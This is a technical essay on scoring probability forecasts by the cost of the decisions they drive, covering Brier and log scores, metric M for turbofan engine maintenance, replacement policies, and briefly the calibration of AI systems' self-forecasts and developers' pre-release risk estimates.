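# Scoring Forecasts by the Decisions They Drive: From Predictive Maintenance to AI Risk Forecasts

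## Scoring a forecast by its accuracy or by the decisions it drives

Predictive maintenance is the practice of servicing a machine when measurements point to a coming failure, instead of on a fixed schedule. Engineers can judge the forecasts it depends on in two ways. They can compare each forecast with what happened and compute a statistical error, or they can add up the cost of the resulting maintenance, including the parts they replaced too early and the breakdowns they failed to prevent. These methods often rank forecasts differently, because a forecast with a small average error can lead to more expensive maintenance than a fairly crude one if more of its errors result in early replacements or breakdowns.

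The same choice now arises in artificial intelligence. AI systems estimate how likely they are to fail at a task before they start it. Developers, the companies that build AI models and decide whether to release them, estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. People use these estimates to decide whether to give a job to an AI system or do it themselves, and whether to release a model. One could score such forecasts as a maintenance engineer would, by the losses that result from these decisions. Judging whether that works requires theory that statisticians and meteorologists developed long before anyone needed it for AI.

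### Accuracy scores and honest forecasters

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.15 chance that a pump fails this month. A single outcome can hardly show whether that number was right, so statisticians average the scores of many forecasts. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.15 scores 0.0225 if the pump survives and 0.7225 if it fails. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The same forecast scores 0.16 if the pump survives and 1.90 if it fails, and the score is infinite if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0. Lower is better for both scores.

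Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) put it in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of failure is q but reports p. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She controls only the last term, which is zero when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a score proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

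Many natural-looking scores are not proper, meaning that a forecaster can sometimes improve her expected score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. One example is the absolute error, |p − y|, where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event has a probability of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.3 + 0.4p, which she minimizes by reporting zero.

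Under any proper score, no forecaster can beat, on average, one who knows the true probabilities. But real forecasters are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

### From a forecast to a cost

Suppose an operator can pay C for a precaution against a failure that would cost L, a larger sum. The precaution always works, and it costs the same whether or not a failure was coming. If p is the probability of failure without the precaution, going without it costs pL on average, so the precaution is cheaper when pL is greater than C, that is, when p exceeds C/L. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example of such a choice, an airline deciding whether to cancel a flight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues,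 2025) traces the cost model back to work by Angstrom in 1922.

"Act when the forecast exceeds C/L" is a policy, a rule fixed in advance that turns a forecast into an action. Under a policy, every forecast has a decision loss (sometimes called decision-focused loss), which is the cost of the action it leads to, given what then happens. Here this loss is C if the operator takes the precaution, L if she does not and the failure occurs, and zero otherwise.

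Part of that loss is unavoidable. An operator with perfect foresight would still pay C for every impending failure, so her average expense would be C times the frequency of failures, according to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. A forecast's regret is its decision loss minus the loss under perfect foresight. The regret is C for a false alarm (a precaution taken when no failure was coming) and L − C for a miss (a failure for which no precaution was taken). Engineers who repeatedly replace the same part can make the comparison with long-run costs, which is the idea behind a measure called metric M.

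A plant has 100 worn pumps, of which 15 will fail this month, and 100 sound pumps, of which 5 will fail. An overhaul costs 1,000 dollars and a breakdown 10,000, so the threshold C/L is 0.10. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give the sound pumps a failure probability of 0.05, which is correct. The correct probability for the worn pumps is 0.15, but Ana forecasts 0.09 and Ben forecasts 0.40.

| | Forecast for worn pumps | Brier score | Overhauls | Breakdowns | Decision loss (thousand dollars) | Regret (thousand dollars) |
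|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.09 | 0.089 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 180 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.119 | 100 | 5 | 150 | 130 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 or 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Ana has the better Brier score and the better logarithmic score (0.320 against 0.385), yet her forecasts cost the plant 50,000 dollars more than Ben's. None of her forecasts triggers an overhaul, so the plant pays exactly what it would have paid with no forecasts and no overhauls. For the worn pumps, she forecasts 0.09 when the true probability is 0.15, a small error that puts her forecast below the 0.10 threshold for an overhaul. Ben's forecast of 0.40 is off by about four times as much, but it does no harm because the forecast and the true probability are both above the threshold.

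The ranking reverses if an overhaul costs 3,000 dollars. The threshold rises to 0.30, and Ben's forecasts now trigger 100 overhauls that are not worth their price. His decision loss becomes 350,000 dollars, while Ana's stays at 200,000.

AI systems also produce errors of this sort. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, asked Jev, a hosted AI decision service, for the probability of the same event in two request formats. The exact answer was about 0.694, but Jev returned 0.84 in one format and 0.97 in the other. A wrong answer carried a loss of 1 and declining to answer a loss of 0.10, so the policy was to answer only at 0.90 or above. The policy therefore declined to answer at 0.84, for a loss of 0.10, but answered at 0.97, for an expected loss of about 0.306. Across 1,000 such problems, switching the format changed the action in 32.8%.

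A fair objection to the pump example is that an operator who kept records would soon notice that pumps Ana rates at 0.09 fail 15% of the time, and would start to overhaul them anyway. Flores and colleagues, citing earlier theoretical work, point out that picking the best threshold for a badly calibrated forecaster amounts to correcting the forecasts. After that correction, Ana and Ben are equally useful, because both can tell worn pumps from sound ones. But the correction requires a track record that includes failures. An operator who sees twenty breakdowns a month will soon have one, but no such record exists for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

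### Every proper score is an average of decision losses

Scoring a forecast by its accuracy is closely related to scoring it by the cost of the decisions it drives. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gave a single method of comparing forecasters that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. In Gneiting and Raftery's rigorous version, leaving technical conditions aside, a score for yes-or-no events is proper exactly when it is a weighted average of regrets over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had found an integral of this kind in 1966, and Schervish recognized that it runs over decision problems with different cost ratios. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) later extended the result from probabilities to forecasts of quantities.

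To see how it works, write θ for the threshold C/L and measure all costs in units of L. A false alarm then carries a regret of θ and a miss a regret of 1 − θ. If R(θ; p, y) is the regret that forecast p brings to an operator with threshold θ when the outcome is y, every proper score has the form

S(p, y) = ∫ R(θ; p, y) w(θ) dθ, with θ running from 0 to 1,

where the weight w(θ) is never negative. The Brier score is the case where w equals 2 everywhere. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) has the check in two lines. If no failure comes, the only operators with any regret are those whose thresholds lie below p, because they took a needless precaution, and the integral of 2θ from 0 to p is p². If the failure does come, the regret falls on operators with thresholds above p, who did nothing, and the integral of 2(1 − θ) from p to 1 is (1 − p)².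 Those are the two values of the Brier score.

In the pump example, Ana's forecast for the worn pumps leads to the wrong action only for operators with thresholds between 0.09 and 0.15. Ben's does so for those between 0.15 and 0.40, and the mistakes at the far end of that range cost more. Ana's forecast therefore does better on average across all possible operators. But this plant's threshold is 0.10, where only Ana's forecast leads to the wrong action, and the other thresholds are irrelevant to its decisions. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, criticizes the Brier score in general on the same grounds, because it gives a threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 5%, even for someone who uses only one of them.

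The logarithmic score has the weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes as growing without bound near 0 and 1. The weight at a threshold of 0.001 is about 250 times the weight at 0.5. This matters for disasters because the threshold C/L is tiny when the loss is far larger than the cost of a precaution. The Brier score places only 1% of its weight on all thresholds below 0.01 combined, so it would barely change if a forecaster were very bad at telling a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk.

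If one forecaster has lower average regret than another at every threshold, she also has the better score under every proper rule, so the choice of weights doesn't change who ranks higher. To check for this, Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average regret against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. When the curves cross, as Ana's and Ben's do, someone has to decide how much weight to give each threshold.

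Choosing between an accuracy score and a decision loss therefore means choosing which decisions to weight. An accuracy score spreads the weight over a large imaginary population of users, while decision loss puts all of it on one user's threshold. Decision loss is clearly right for a plant that knows its costs, but the scorer must know C and L, and the result may be worthless to anyone with a different ratio. *Predictability and economic value*, a text from the European weather centre ECMWF, warns that no single score can inform a range of different users. Decision loss is also proper but not strictly proper, because Gneiting and Raftery's condition for a strictly proper score requires some weight on every interval of thresholds. Honesty never increases a forecaster's expected loss, but she can also exaggerate a good deal without increasing it. With a threshold of 0.10, for example, a forecaster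 who believes the probability is 0.15 loses nothing by reporting 0.40.

As a compromise, Flores and colleagues propose averaging regret only over the thresholds that users might plausibly have, such as 5% to 20%. They had medicine in mind, where critics had objected that the Brier score gives weight to cost ratios no clinician would consider. Their approach seems a sensible default when people know the costs only roughly, but it is not yet common practice. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that the most common measure at two of them was accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. Accuracy is itself a decision loss with C/L set at 1/2, so a miss and a false alarm count the same.

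### Forecasts by an AI system and forecasts by its developer

When an AI system forecasts its own failure, the decision problem is similar to the one for the pumps. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of contracts for coding tasks. A model gained a dollar for solving a task, lost a dollar for failing and got nothing for declining. Relative to success, declining costs one dollar and failing costs two, so C/L is 1/2. The researchers picked tasks so that each model had an even chance of being able to solve the next one. All the models overestimated their chances. Their choices were poor but roughly rational given those estimates, so the problem was in the forecasts rather than the decision policy. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same overconfidence in newer models, whose estimates before starting command-line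 computing tasks exceeded their true success rate by 13 to 41 percentage points.

Researchers often grade such forecasts only by ranking, meaning whether the system gave higher probabilities to the tasks it went on to complete. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, object that two systems can rank tasks alike but assign very different probabilities, and that the decision to hand a task to a human depends on the probability. A ranking alone doesn't show whether a task's probability is above or below the threshold for handing it over.

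A developer's forecast covers how a whole model will behave after release, across everything people will do with it. It may include failures of the model itself or misuse, which is harm that people use the model to do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method, in which the company takes recent conversations, has the unreleased model write new replies, and counts how often it misbehaves. The counts help OpenAI make decisions about its releases. A developer makes only a handful of release decisions in a year, whereas the plant made 200 decisions about pumps in a month.

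These forecasts are hard to score by the decisions they drive for two reasons. First, the worst outcomes are rare. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Until a rare disaster happens, whoever ignored the risk has the lower decision loss, because only the precautions have added to the loss. Second, the developer sets the policy its forecast feeds, whereas Ana could not choose the price of an overhaul. A developer that picks its own threshold can make a forecast look harmless by moving that threshold, and much of the loss L may fall on other people. Holding a model back also removes the evidence of what it would have done, so forecasts that change the action taken need special scoring rules.

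## Turbofan engines: remaining-life forecasts scored by maintenance cost

Research on turbofans, the jet engines that power most airliners, can avoid both of these difficulties. Researchers can run simulated engines until they fail, which gives them plenty of failures to learn from, and they can set the maintenance policy before any forecast arrives. They forecast remaining useful life (RUL), the time a component has left before it fails. Engineers count RUL in cycles, usually one per flight, and call this kind of forecasting prognostics. For years they judged the forecasts only by the size of the errors, and many still do.

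### Scores based on prediction error

In 2008 NASA ran a forecasting competition for a conference on prognostics. According to NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge*, contestants received sensor readings from a fleet of unnamed machines. Each test record stopped some time before the machine failed, and contestants had to forecast how many cycles the machine had left. The machines were turbofans simulated in a NASA program called C-MAPSS. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, by Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, describes how they simulated wear by imposing losses of flow and efficiency that grew exponentially until a health index reached zero.

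Let d be the forecast minus the true RUL, so that a positive d means the engine fails sooner than forecast. Each engine then adds to the contestant's score

exp(d/10) − 1 if d is zero or more, and exp(−d/13) − 1 if d is negative.

Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores zero. A forecast that is 10 cycles late adds 1.72, and one that is 10 cycles early adds 1.16. At 50 cycles the penalties are 147 for late and 46 for early, and at 100 cycles they are about 22,000 and 2,200. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, gives the usual reason for the asymmetry. A late forecast can lead to a failure in flight, while an early one only wastes part of a component's life.

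The score rightly penalizes late errors more than early ones, but its formula doesn't use any operator's prices. A late error counts 1.5 times as much as an early one at 10 cycles and 10 times as much at 100, whereas a breakdown costs roughly the same however late the forecast was. A few bad forecasts can also dominate the score. One engine forecast 100 cycles late adds as much as about 12,800 engines forecast 10 cycles late. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) recommends also watching ordinary error measures, because the exponential makes the score so sensitive to outliers.

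The score also rewards caution that has little to do with maintenance. Suppose a forecaster thinks an engine is equally likely to have 50 or 100 cycles left. Her expected score is best if she reports about 70, a little below the midpoint. But if a breakdown costs ten times as much as a planned replacement, the operator should take the engine out of service before 50 cycles are up, and can't tell this from a forecast of 70. Contestants adapted to the score. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) reports that two of the three winning teams capped their forecasts, one of them expressly to reduce the risk of a heavy penalty for overestimating remaining life. The organizers had changed the distribution of remaining lives in the final data set, partly to catch such methods.

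Ramasso and Saxena also computed other error measures for the ten best entries. In the final round, the sixth-placed entry had lower mean squared and mean absolute errors than the fourth- and fifth-placed entries. The runner-up had a lower mean absolute error than the winner. Ramasso and Saxena concluded that there may be no universal measure of performance, and that the choice of measure should depend on what matters in the application.

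In *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2010) criticized the standard measures for a different reason. An engine's forecast changes as new readings come in, and averaging over all those forecasts hides whether they improve as failure approaches. They proposed four measures that track a forecast over time, two of which became well known.

The prognostic horizon is the time between the first sufficiently accurate forecast and the failure. A forecast is accurate enough when it assigns at least a set probability β to an interval around the true failure time, with a margin α chosen by the user. For an engine that fails at cycle 200, an α of 10% gives an interval from cycle 180 to cycle 220. If the forecasts first meet the requirement at cycle 120, the prognostic horizon is 80 cycles. A longer horizon is better because it leaves more time to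 act.

Alpha-lambda accuracy is a yes-or-no test at one moment. The user picks a fraction λ of the period between the first forecast and the failure, and checks whether the forecast at that point is off by no more than a fraction α of the true RUL. Suppose the first forecast for the same engine, which fails at cycle 200, came at cycle 100. If λ is 0.5, the test falls at cycle 150, when the true RUL is 50 cycles. If α is 0.1, the forecast must put enough probability between 45 and 55 cycles to pass. Because α is a fraction of the true RUL, the permitted error shrinks as the engine gets closer to failure.

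Neither measure depends on what the operator does with the forecast. An operator who decides every ten cycles whether to replace an engine mainly needs to know whether it will survive the next ten. A forecaster could fail the test at cycle 150 and still prompt the replacement at the right time, or pass it and then miss the failure. Saxena and colleagues advise users to choose α, λ and β based on repair times, the cost of false alarms and the cost of failures. They give no formula and leave cost-benefit analysis out of their scope, though they mention a 2008 tool by Drummond and Yang that estimated how much money a forecasting algorithm would save. A year later, *Prognostic Performance Metrics* (Goebel, Saxena and colleagues, 2011) still separated cost measures, such as return on investment, from measures of how well an algorithm forecasts. The cost measures were for judging whether a forecasting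 system was worth funding.

Error scores are still common. *CruiseBench* (2026), a benchmark for engine forecasts, uses the 2008 formula with the same constants. The PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025) had contestants forecast three maintenance events for simulated engines and scored the forecasts by squared error. Late errors counted twice as much as early ones, and an error about an event 100 cycles away counted half as much as the same error about an imminent event. Giving more weight to imminent events brings the score closer to the decision, since forecasts matter most when maintenance is nearly due. But the two-to-one penalty for lateness was the same for washing a compressor as for sending a turbine to the workshop, and mistakes about these two jobs are very unlikely to cost the same.

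### Deriving metric M

In *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) base their metric on maintenance cost instead. (Co-author Kai Goebel had administered the 2008 competition.) In their basic setting, an operator decides every ten cycles whether to replace an engine. A preventive replacement, made before the engine fails, costs c_p. A corrective replacement, made after it fails, has a higher cost, c_c, which includes the longer downtime. The cost ratio is c_p/c_c.

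A plain sum of costs would be misleading here, because an operator can avoid every breakdown by replacing engines absurdly early. What matters is the cost per cycle of use over the long run. Let C be the cost of replacing one engine and T the number of cycles it served. If each new engine is as good as the last one was when new, then over a long stretch of N cycles the operator gets through about N/E[T] engines and pays E[C] on average for each. Dividing the total by N gives the long-run cost per cycle,

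R = E[C] / E[T].

Mathematicians call this the renewal-reward theorem. An analyst can estimate R from data by applying the policy to n engines and dividing their total replacement cost by their total cycles of use. It's wrong to average the engines' individual costs per cycle, as Kamariotis and colleagues find some papers do. Suppose one engine leaves service after 100 cycles at a cost of 1 and another fails after 300 at a cost of 10. The operator has paid 11 for 400 cycles, or 0.0275 per cycle, but the average of the two engines' rates is 0.0217.

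An operator with perfect forecasts would replace each engine at the last decision point before its failure. An engine due to fail at cycle 247 would leave service at cycle 240, and every replacement would cost c_p. This gives the unavoidable cost per cycle, R_perfect. Metric M is the relative excess over it:

M = (R − R_perfect) / R_perfect.

M is therefore the regret per cycle as a share of the cost per cycle with perfect foresight. Its best value is zero, and an M of 10% means that the operator pays 10% more per cycle than it would with perfect foresight.

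Two kinds of mistake raise M, and a little algebra separates them. Let f be the share of engines that fail in service, k the cost ratio, T the average life the operator gets from an engine, and T_perfect the average life under perfect forecasts. Then

M = [1 + f(1/k − 1)] × (T_perfect / T) − 1.

The bracketed term accounts for the cost of misses, and the fraction T_perfect/T accounts for the cost of replacing engines too early. Early replacement takes the place of false alarms here because every engine fails eventually. Each percentage point of failures adds about 9 points to M at a cost ratio of 0.1 and about 99 points at a cost ratio of 0.01.

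Any estimate of M from a limited number of engines is uncertain. Kamariotis and colleagues use a standard approximation for the variance of the estimated cost rate:

Var[R] ≈ (1/n) × { Var[C]/E[T]² + E[C]² Var[T]/E[T]⁴ − 2 E[C] Cov[C, T]/E[T]³ }.

The first term comes from the spread in costs, which exists only because some engines fail and others don't. The second comes from the spread in service lives, and the third corrects for any correlation between replacement cost and service life. Dividing by R_perfect² gives the variance of M if R_perfect is known exactly. Because of the factor 1/n, halving the standard error takes four times as many engines.

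### Three policies for replacing an engine

M depends on the policy as well as the forecast, so Kamariotis and colleagues compared three policies. Under policy 1, the operator replaces the engine when the forecast probability that it will fail before the next decision point reaches a threshold. Earlier researchers had set this threshold equal to the cost ratio, by the same reasoning that gave the threshold C/L for the pumps.

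That reasoning fails for an engine because waiting only postpones the cost of a replacement, and the operator gains just ten more cycles of use. If c_p is 1, c_c is 10, engines last about 220 cycles and forecasts are nearly perfect, the fleet costs about 1/220 per cycle, so ten more cycles are worth about 0.045. To get them, the operator risks paying 10 for a replacement that would have cost 1. If q is the probability of failure in those ten cycles, the expected extra cost is 9q. Waiting is worthwhile only when 9q is less than 0.045, so q must be below about 0.005, one-twentieth of the cost ratio of 0.1.

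This calculation is rough, partly because it ignores the sensor readings from the next ten cycles. Those readings may improve the forecast, which is a reason to wait and so to set the threshold somewhat higher. The best threshold therefore has to be found from data, by trying many values on engines whose failure times are known and keeping the one with the lowest M.

Policies 2 and 3 need a forecast of the full probability distribution of the failure time. At each decision point, the operator computes the best age at which to replace the engine, and replaces it immediately if it would reach that age by the next decision point. If P(t) is the forecast probability that the engine survives to a planned replacement age t, the expected cost of the replacement is P(t)c_p + (1 − P(t))c_c.

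Policy 2 divides this cost by the expected age at which the engine leaves service and chooses the t with the lowest ratio. It is the most widely used of the policies based on the full distribution. But it applies the renewal-reward formula, which describes a series of engines, to the forecast for a single engine. This in effect assumes that every future engine will have the same forecast, even if the current engine is unusually weak. Kamariotis and colleagues say that earlier papers had not made this incorrect assumption clear.

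They designed policy 3 to remove it. The operator minimizes the expected cost of replacing the current engine plus a charge for the life she throws away:

P(t)c_p + (1 − P(t))c_c + R_fleet × W(t).

Here W(t) is the expected number of cycles the engine would have run beyond age t, and R_fleet is the long-run cost per cycle of the engines that will follow it. Nobody knows R_fleet in advance, but it can't be lower than c_p divided by the average life, which is the cost per cycle under perfect monitoring. It also should not exceed the cost per cycle of replacing engines at the best fixed age without monitoring. A higher R_fleet makes wasted life more expensive, so the operator replaces engines later.

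### Tests on simulated components and engines

To compare the policies with plenty of data, Kamariotis and colleagues first simulated 2,000 components whose lifetimes followed a normal distribution with a mean of 225 cycles and a standard deviation of 40. They generated forecasts by applying random errors, typically a factor of about 1.5, to the true RUL instead of running a real forecasting model.

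For most cost ratios, policies 2 and 3 gave a lower M than policy 1 with its threshold set to the cost ratio. With that threshold, policy 1 led to later replacements, which worked well for many components but let some fail even when failures were very expensive. Policy 3 did better than policy 2, but both were rather conservative and led to some replacements far too early, as one might expect of rules that ignore the better forecasts to come. Policy 1 with an optimized threshold gave the lowest M at every cost ratio, and the best threshold was always below the cost ratio. The researchers chose that threshold on the same 2,000 components they used to evaluate it, which biases the result in its favor, though probably only slightly, because they tuned a single number on so many components.

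They then reduced the typical forecast error to a factor of about 1.16. M fell sharply under all three policies and the differences between them nearly vanished, so the choice of policy matters most when forecasts are poor. Even with 2,000 components, the estimates of M still had a noticeable margin of error.

The second test used actual forecasting models on C-MAPSS. The standard C-MAPSS test records are enough to score a forecast, but they stop before the engine fails, so nobody can tell what would have happened if the operator had waited. That information is needed to score a decision. Kamariotis and colleagues therefore used the 100 engines in one of the training sets, all of which had run to failure. They trained the forecasting models on 80 engines and evaluated them on the other 20.

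They compared four models. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences of data, gave the probability that an engine would fail within the next ten cycles. A naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree gave the same kind of output. The fourth model fitted an exponential wear curve to the sensor data and produced a full distribution of the RUL. As long as each model supplies the inputs the policy uses, M can compare a model that forecasts a number of cycles with one that forecasts a probability, which is hard to do with ordinary error measures.

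The LSTM had the lowest M, and the other three models were roughly level. Policy 1 did better than policy 3 for every model except the decision tree, where the two were about equal. The simulated components had shown the opposite, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this difference because 20 engines are too few for a reliable estimate.

Optimizing the threshold on the 80 training engines lowered M further on the other 20. But for most of the models, the best threshold was high and stayed the same across the whole range of cost ratios, contrary to what the theory suggests. The models overestimated the probability of failure, and a high threshold compensated for this bias. An operator with a good enough track record of Ana's pump forecasts could have corrected them in the same way.

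Kamariotis and colleagues also considered an operator who must order each replacement part 20 cycles ahead. A late part leaves the engine idle at a cost of 10 per cycle, and an early part costs 1 per cycle to store. A preventive replacement costs 100. The operator orders a part when the forecast probability of failure within the next 30 cycles (the delivery time plus one ten-cycle step) passes a threshold, and replaces the engine under a separate rule like policy 1. The LSTM again had the lowest M, but the added costs made M much higher than before for all four models.

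Part of that increase was due to the policy rather than the forecasts. One engine was due to fail at cycle 200. Based on the LSTM's forecasts, the policy called for ordering a new part at cycle 170 and making the replacement at cycle 180, ten cycles before the part could arrive. The replacement rule didn't check whether a part was in stock, and the resulting delay cost 100, as much as the replacement itself. Someone who saw only M could easily blame the LSTM. Optimizing the thresholds, to 0.11 for ordering and 0.5 for replacement, greatly improved the result with the same forecasting model.

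### What one failure does to metric M

The study gives the LSTM's replacement times for all 20 evaluation engines at a cost ratio of 0.1, so the calculation of M is easy to follow. Under policy 1, no engine failed and the engines served 4,330 cycles in total, compared with 4,400 under perfect forecasts. Because there were no failures, the cost of each replacement cancels out, and M is 4,400/4,330 − 1, or 1.62%. No engine failed under policy 3 either, but the operator replaced 13 engines ten cycles earlier than under policy 1. This reduced total use to 4,200 cycles and raised M to 4.76%.

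If one of the 20 engines had failed under policy 1, with total use unchanged, the operator would have paid for 19 preventive replacements and one corrective replacement. At a cost ratio of 0.1, the corrective replacement costs as much as ten preventive ones, so the total would be 29 units instead of 20, and M would rise to 47%. At a cost ratio of 0.01, the total would be 119 units and M would be 505%.

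| | Engines that fail | Cycles of use | M at cost ratio 0.1 | M at cost ratio 0.01, same replacement times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 4,400 | 0% | 0% |
| Policy 1 | 0 | 4,330 | 1.62% | 1.62% |
| Policy 3 | 0 | 4,200 | 4.76% | 4.76% |
| Policy 1, with one supposed failure | 1 | 4,330 | 47% | 505% |

The gap between 1.62% and 4.76% is tiny compared with the effect of a single failure. Policy 3 looks worse because its extra ten cycles of safety margin added cost without preventing a failure in this sample. In a larger sample they might have prevented one, and the ranking could easily reverse. If 5% of all engines would fail under some policy, a test of 20 engines still has a 36% chance of including no failures. The test would then give an M of a percent or two for a policy whose true M is nearly 50%.

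The variance formula is little help when no engine in the sample fails, because the estimated spread in costs is then zero and only the spread in service lives is left. For the 20 engines under policy 1, it gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. This is too high in one respect, because the perfect benchmark comes from the same engines, so an unusually long-lived sample lowers both cost rates together. More importantly, it is far too low in another, since a true failure rate of 5% and a cost ratio of 0.1 would give a standard error of about 45 points.

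Optimizing the threshold makes this problem worse. At a cost ratio of 0.01, Kamariotis and colleagues found that the best threshold for the LSTM on the 80 training engines was 0.85. At that setting, no engine failed and the operator wasted as little life as possible. Two engines failed when they raised the threshold to 0.9. By the formula for M given earlier, those two failures alone would push M to around 250%. At a cost ratio of 0.5, they would add only about 2.5 percentage points.

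The best threshold was so close to a disastrous one because, when failures are very expensive, minimizing cost on a sample means delaying replacements until just before the first engine in that sample would fail. A new batch of engines may well include one that fails a little sooner. A prudent operator would therefore stay below the optimized threshold, but that margin counts only as waste in the M computed on the training engines.

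### What metric M requires

Computing M requires knowing the costs. Kamariotis and colleagues argue that rough estimates from experienced engineers are good enough, since error scores ignore costs. That seems right when one forecaster is better at every plausible cost ratio, as the LSTM was in their test. It is less safe when forecasters make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose that with one forecaster, engines never fail but lose 10% of their useful life, while with another they lose none but 1% of them fail. At a cost ratio of 0.1, the second forecaster is better, with an M of 9% against 11%. At 0.05, the second's M rises to 19% while the first's stays at 11%, so a factor-of-two error in the cost ratio can reverse the ranking. An aircraft engine failure may mean lost lives as well as repairs and downtime, so expecting to estimate its cost within a factor of two seems optimistic.

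M also requires a policy that stays fixed. It scores a forecast and a policy together, so two forecasters' values are comparable only if both feed the same policy, or if each feeds a policy tuned in the same way. The LSTM's M nearly tripled when the researchers switched from policy 1 to policy 3, with no retraining of its basic ten-cycle forecast. (Policy 3 did need a second LSTM, which forecast failure within 20 cycles, to produce a full distribution.)

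The renewal-reward theorem concerns a long series of similar engines, and a reliable estimate requires many more than 20. Kamariotis and colleagues also treat each engine as a single component that the operator can replace independently, whereas in practice maintenance planners have to consider workshop capacity, parts supply and the chance to combine repairs in one visit.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows at once when an engine has failed, stops using it and pays c_c. If a failure could go unnoticed for a while, the engine's lifetime and the cost of the failure would both be uncertain, and that cost would also have to include any damage the fault did in the meantime.

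Each replacement must restore the engine to new condition. This holds if the operator installs a new component, but operators often send engines to a workshop for repair instead. Pankaj, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Maintenance Service Events Prediction Modeling of Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines*, studied the simulated engines from the 2025 competition and found that each major workshop visit restored less of an engine's health than the one before. Domain experts told them that real engines behave the same way. The intervals between repairs then get shorter as the engine ages, so an M estimated from the first interval alone would make maintenance look cheaper than it is.

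Run-to-failure data is the hardest requirement to meet outside a simulation. To compute M, one must know when every engine would have failed, including those that the operator replaced in time. In ordinary service, replacing an engine prevents anyone from observing when it would have failed, a problem known as censoring. Saxena and colleagues call this the paradox of prognostics, because an operator who acts on a warning to avoid the risk of failure can't find out whether the warning was correct. They add that airlines let very few faults develop to failure, and that deliberate run-to-failure experiments are slow and expensive. Engineers may also have to take a machine apart repeatedly during such an experiment to measure its wear, and taking it apart can change how long it lasts.

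Simulated data has filled much of the gap. The C-MAPSS engines are simulated, as are those in the newer *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset Under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), which combines realistic flight conditions with artificial wear. An M computed on such data shows what a forecaster would save if real engines wore out as the simulated ones do. Goebel and colleagues warned that forecasting algorithms rarely perform as well on real machines as they did in a simulator or laboratory.

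## Forecasting models trained to lower maintenance cost

Kamariotis and colleagues used metric M both to compare finished forecasters and to choose hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. But they still trained the models to reduce a statistical error. Other researchers have since trained models to reduce the cost of the maintenance their forecasts lead to. They call this decision-focused learning, a term that also covers similar work on many other planning problems.

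### Training on error and training on cost

Xie, Abdin and Fang (2025), in *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics*, contrast two procedures. In estimate-then-optimize, an engineer trains a model to forecast accurately, then connects it to a policy that chooses when to replace the part. In integrated estimate-optimize, the engineer connects the policy before training. For each engine in the training data, the computer makes a forecast, applies the policy, calculates the regret of the resulting replacement, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

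If the model could output the true probabilities, training on cost would have no advantage over training on accuracy, provided the policy picks the cheapest action for the forecast it receives. Real models only approximate those probabilities. The network in *Decision-Focused Predictive Maintenance* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) outputs only a mean and a standard deviation, so every forecast is a bell curve cut off at both ends, even when the true distribution has a different shape. Such a model can't match the true distribution everywhere. Training on accuracy spreads the misfit over the whole curve, while training on cost tends to shift it to where it doesn't change the replacement date. The model with the smallest prediction error is therefore not in general the one with the smallest decision error, as Mandi and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*.

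Maintenance cost is difficult to use as a training loss. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Suppose an operator can replace an engine only at ten-cycle intervals, and the current forecast leads to a replacement after 40 cycles. A tiny change in a parameter might lengthen the forecast by half a cycle, but the replacement will nearly always stay at 40, leaving the cost unchanged. Occasionally the change moves the replacement to 50, and the cost jumps. Plotted against a parameter, the loss looks like a staircase. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to move the parameters.

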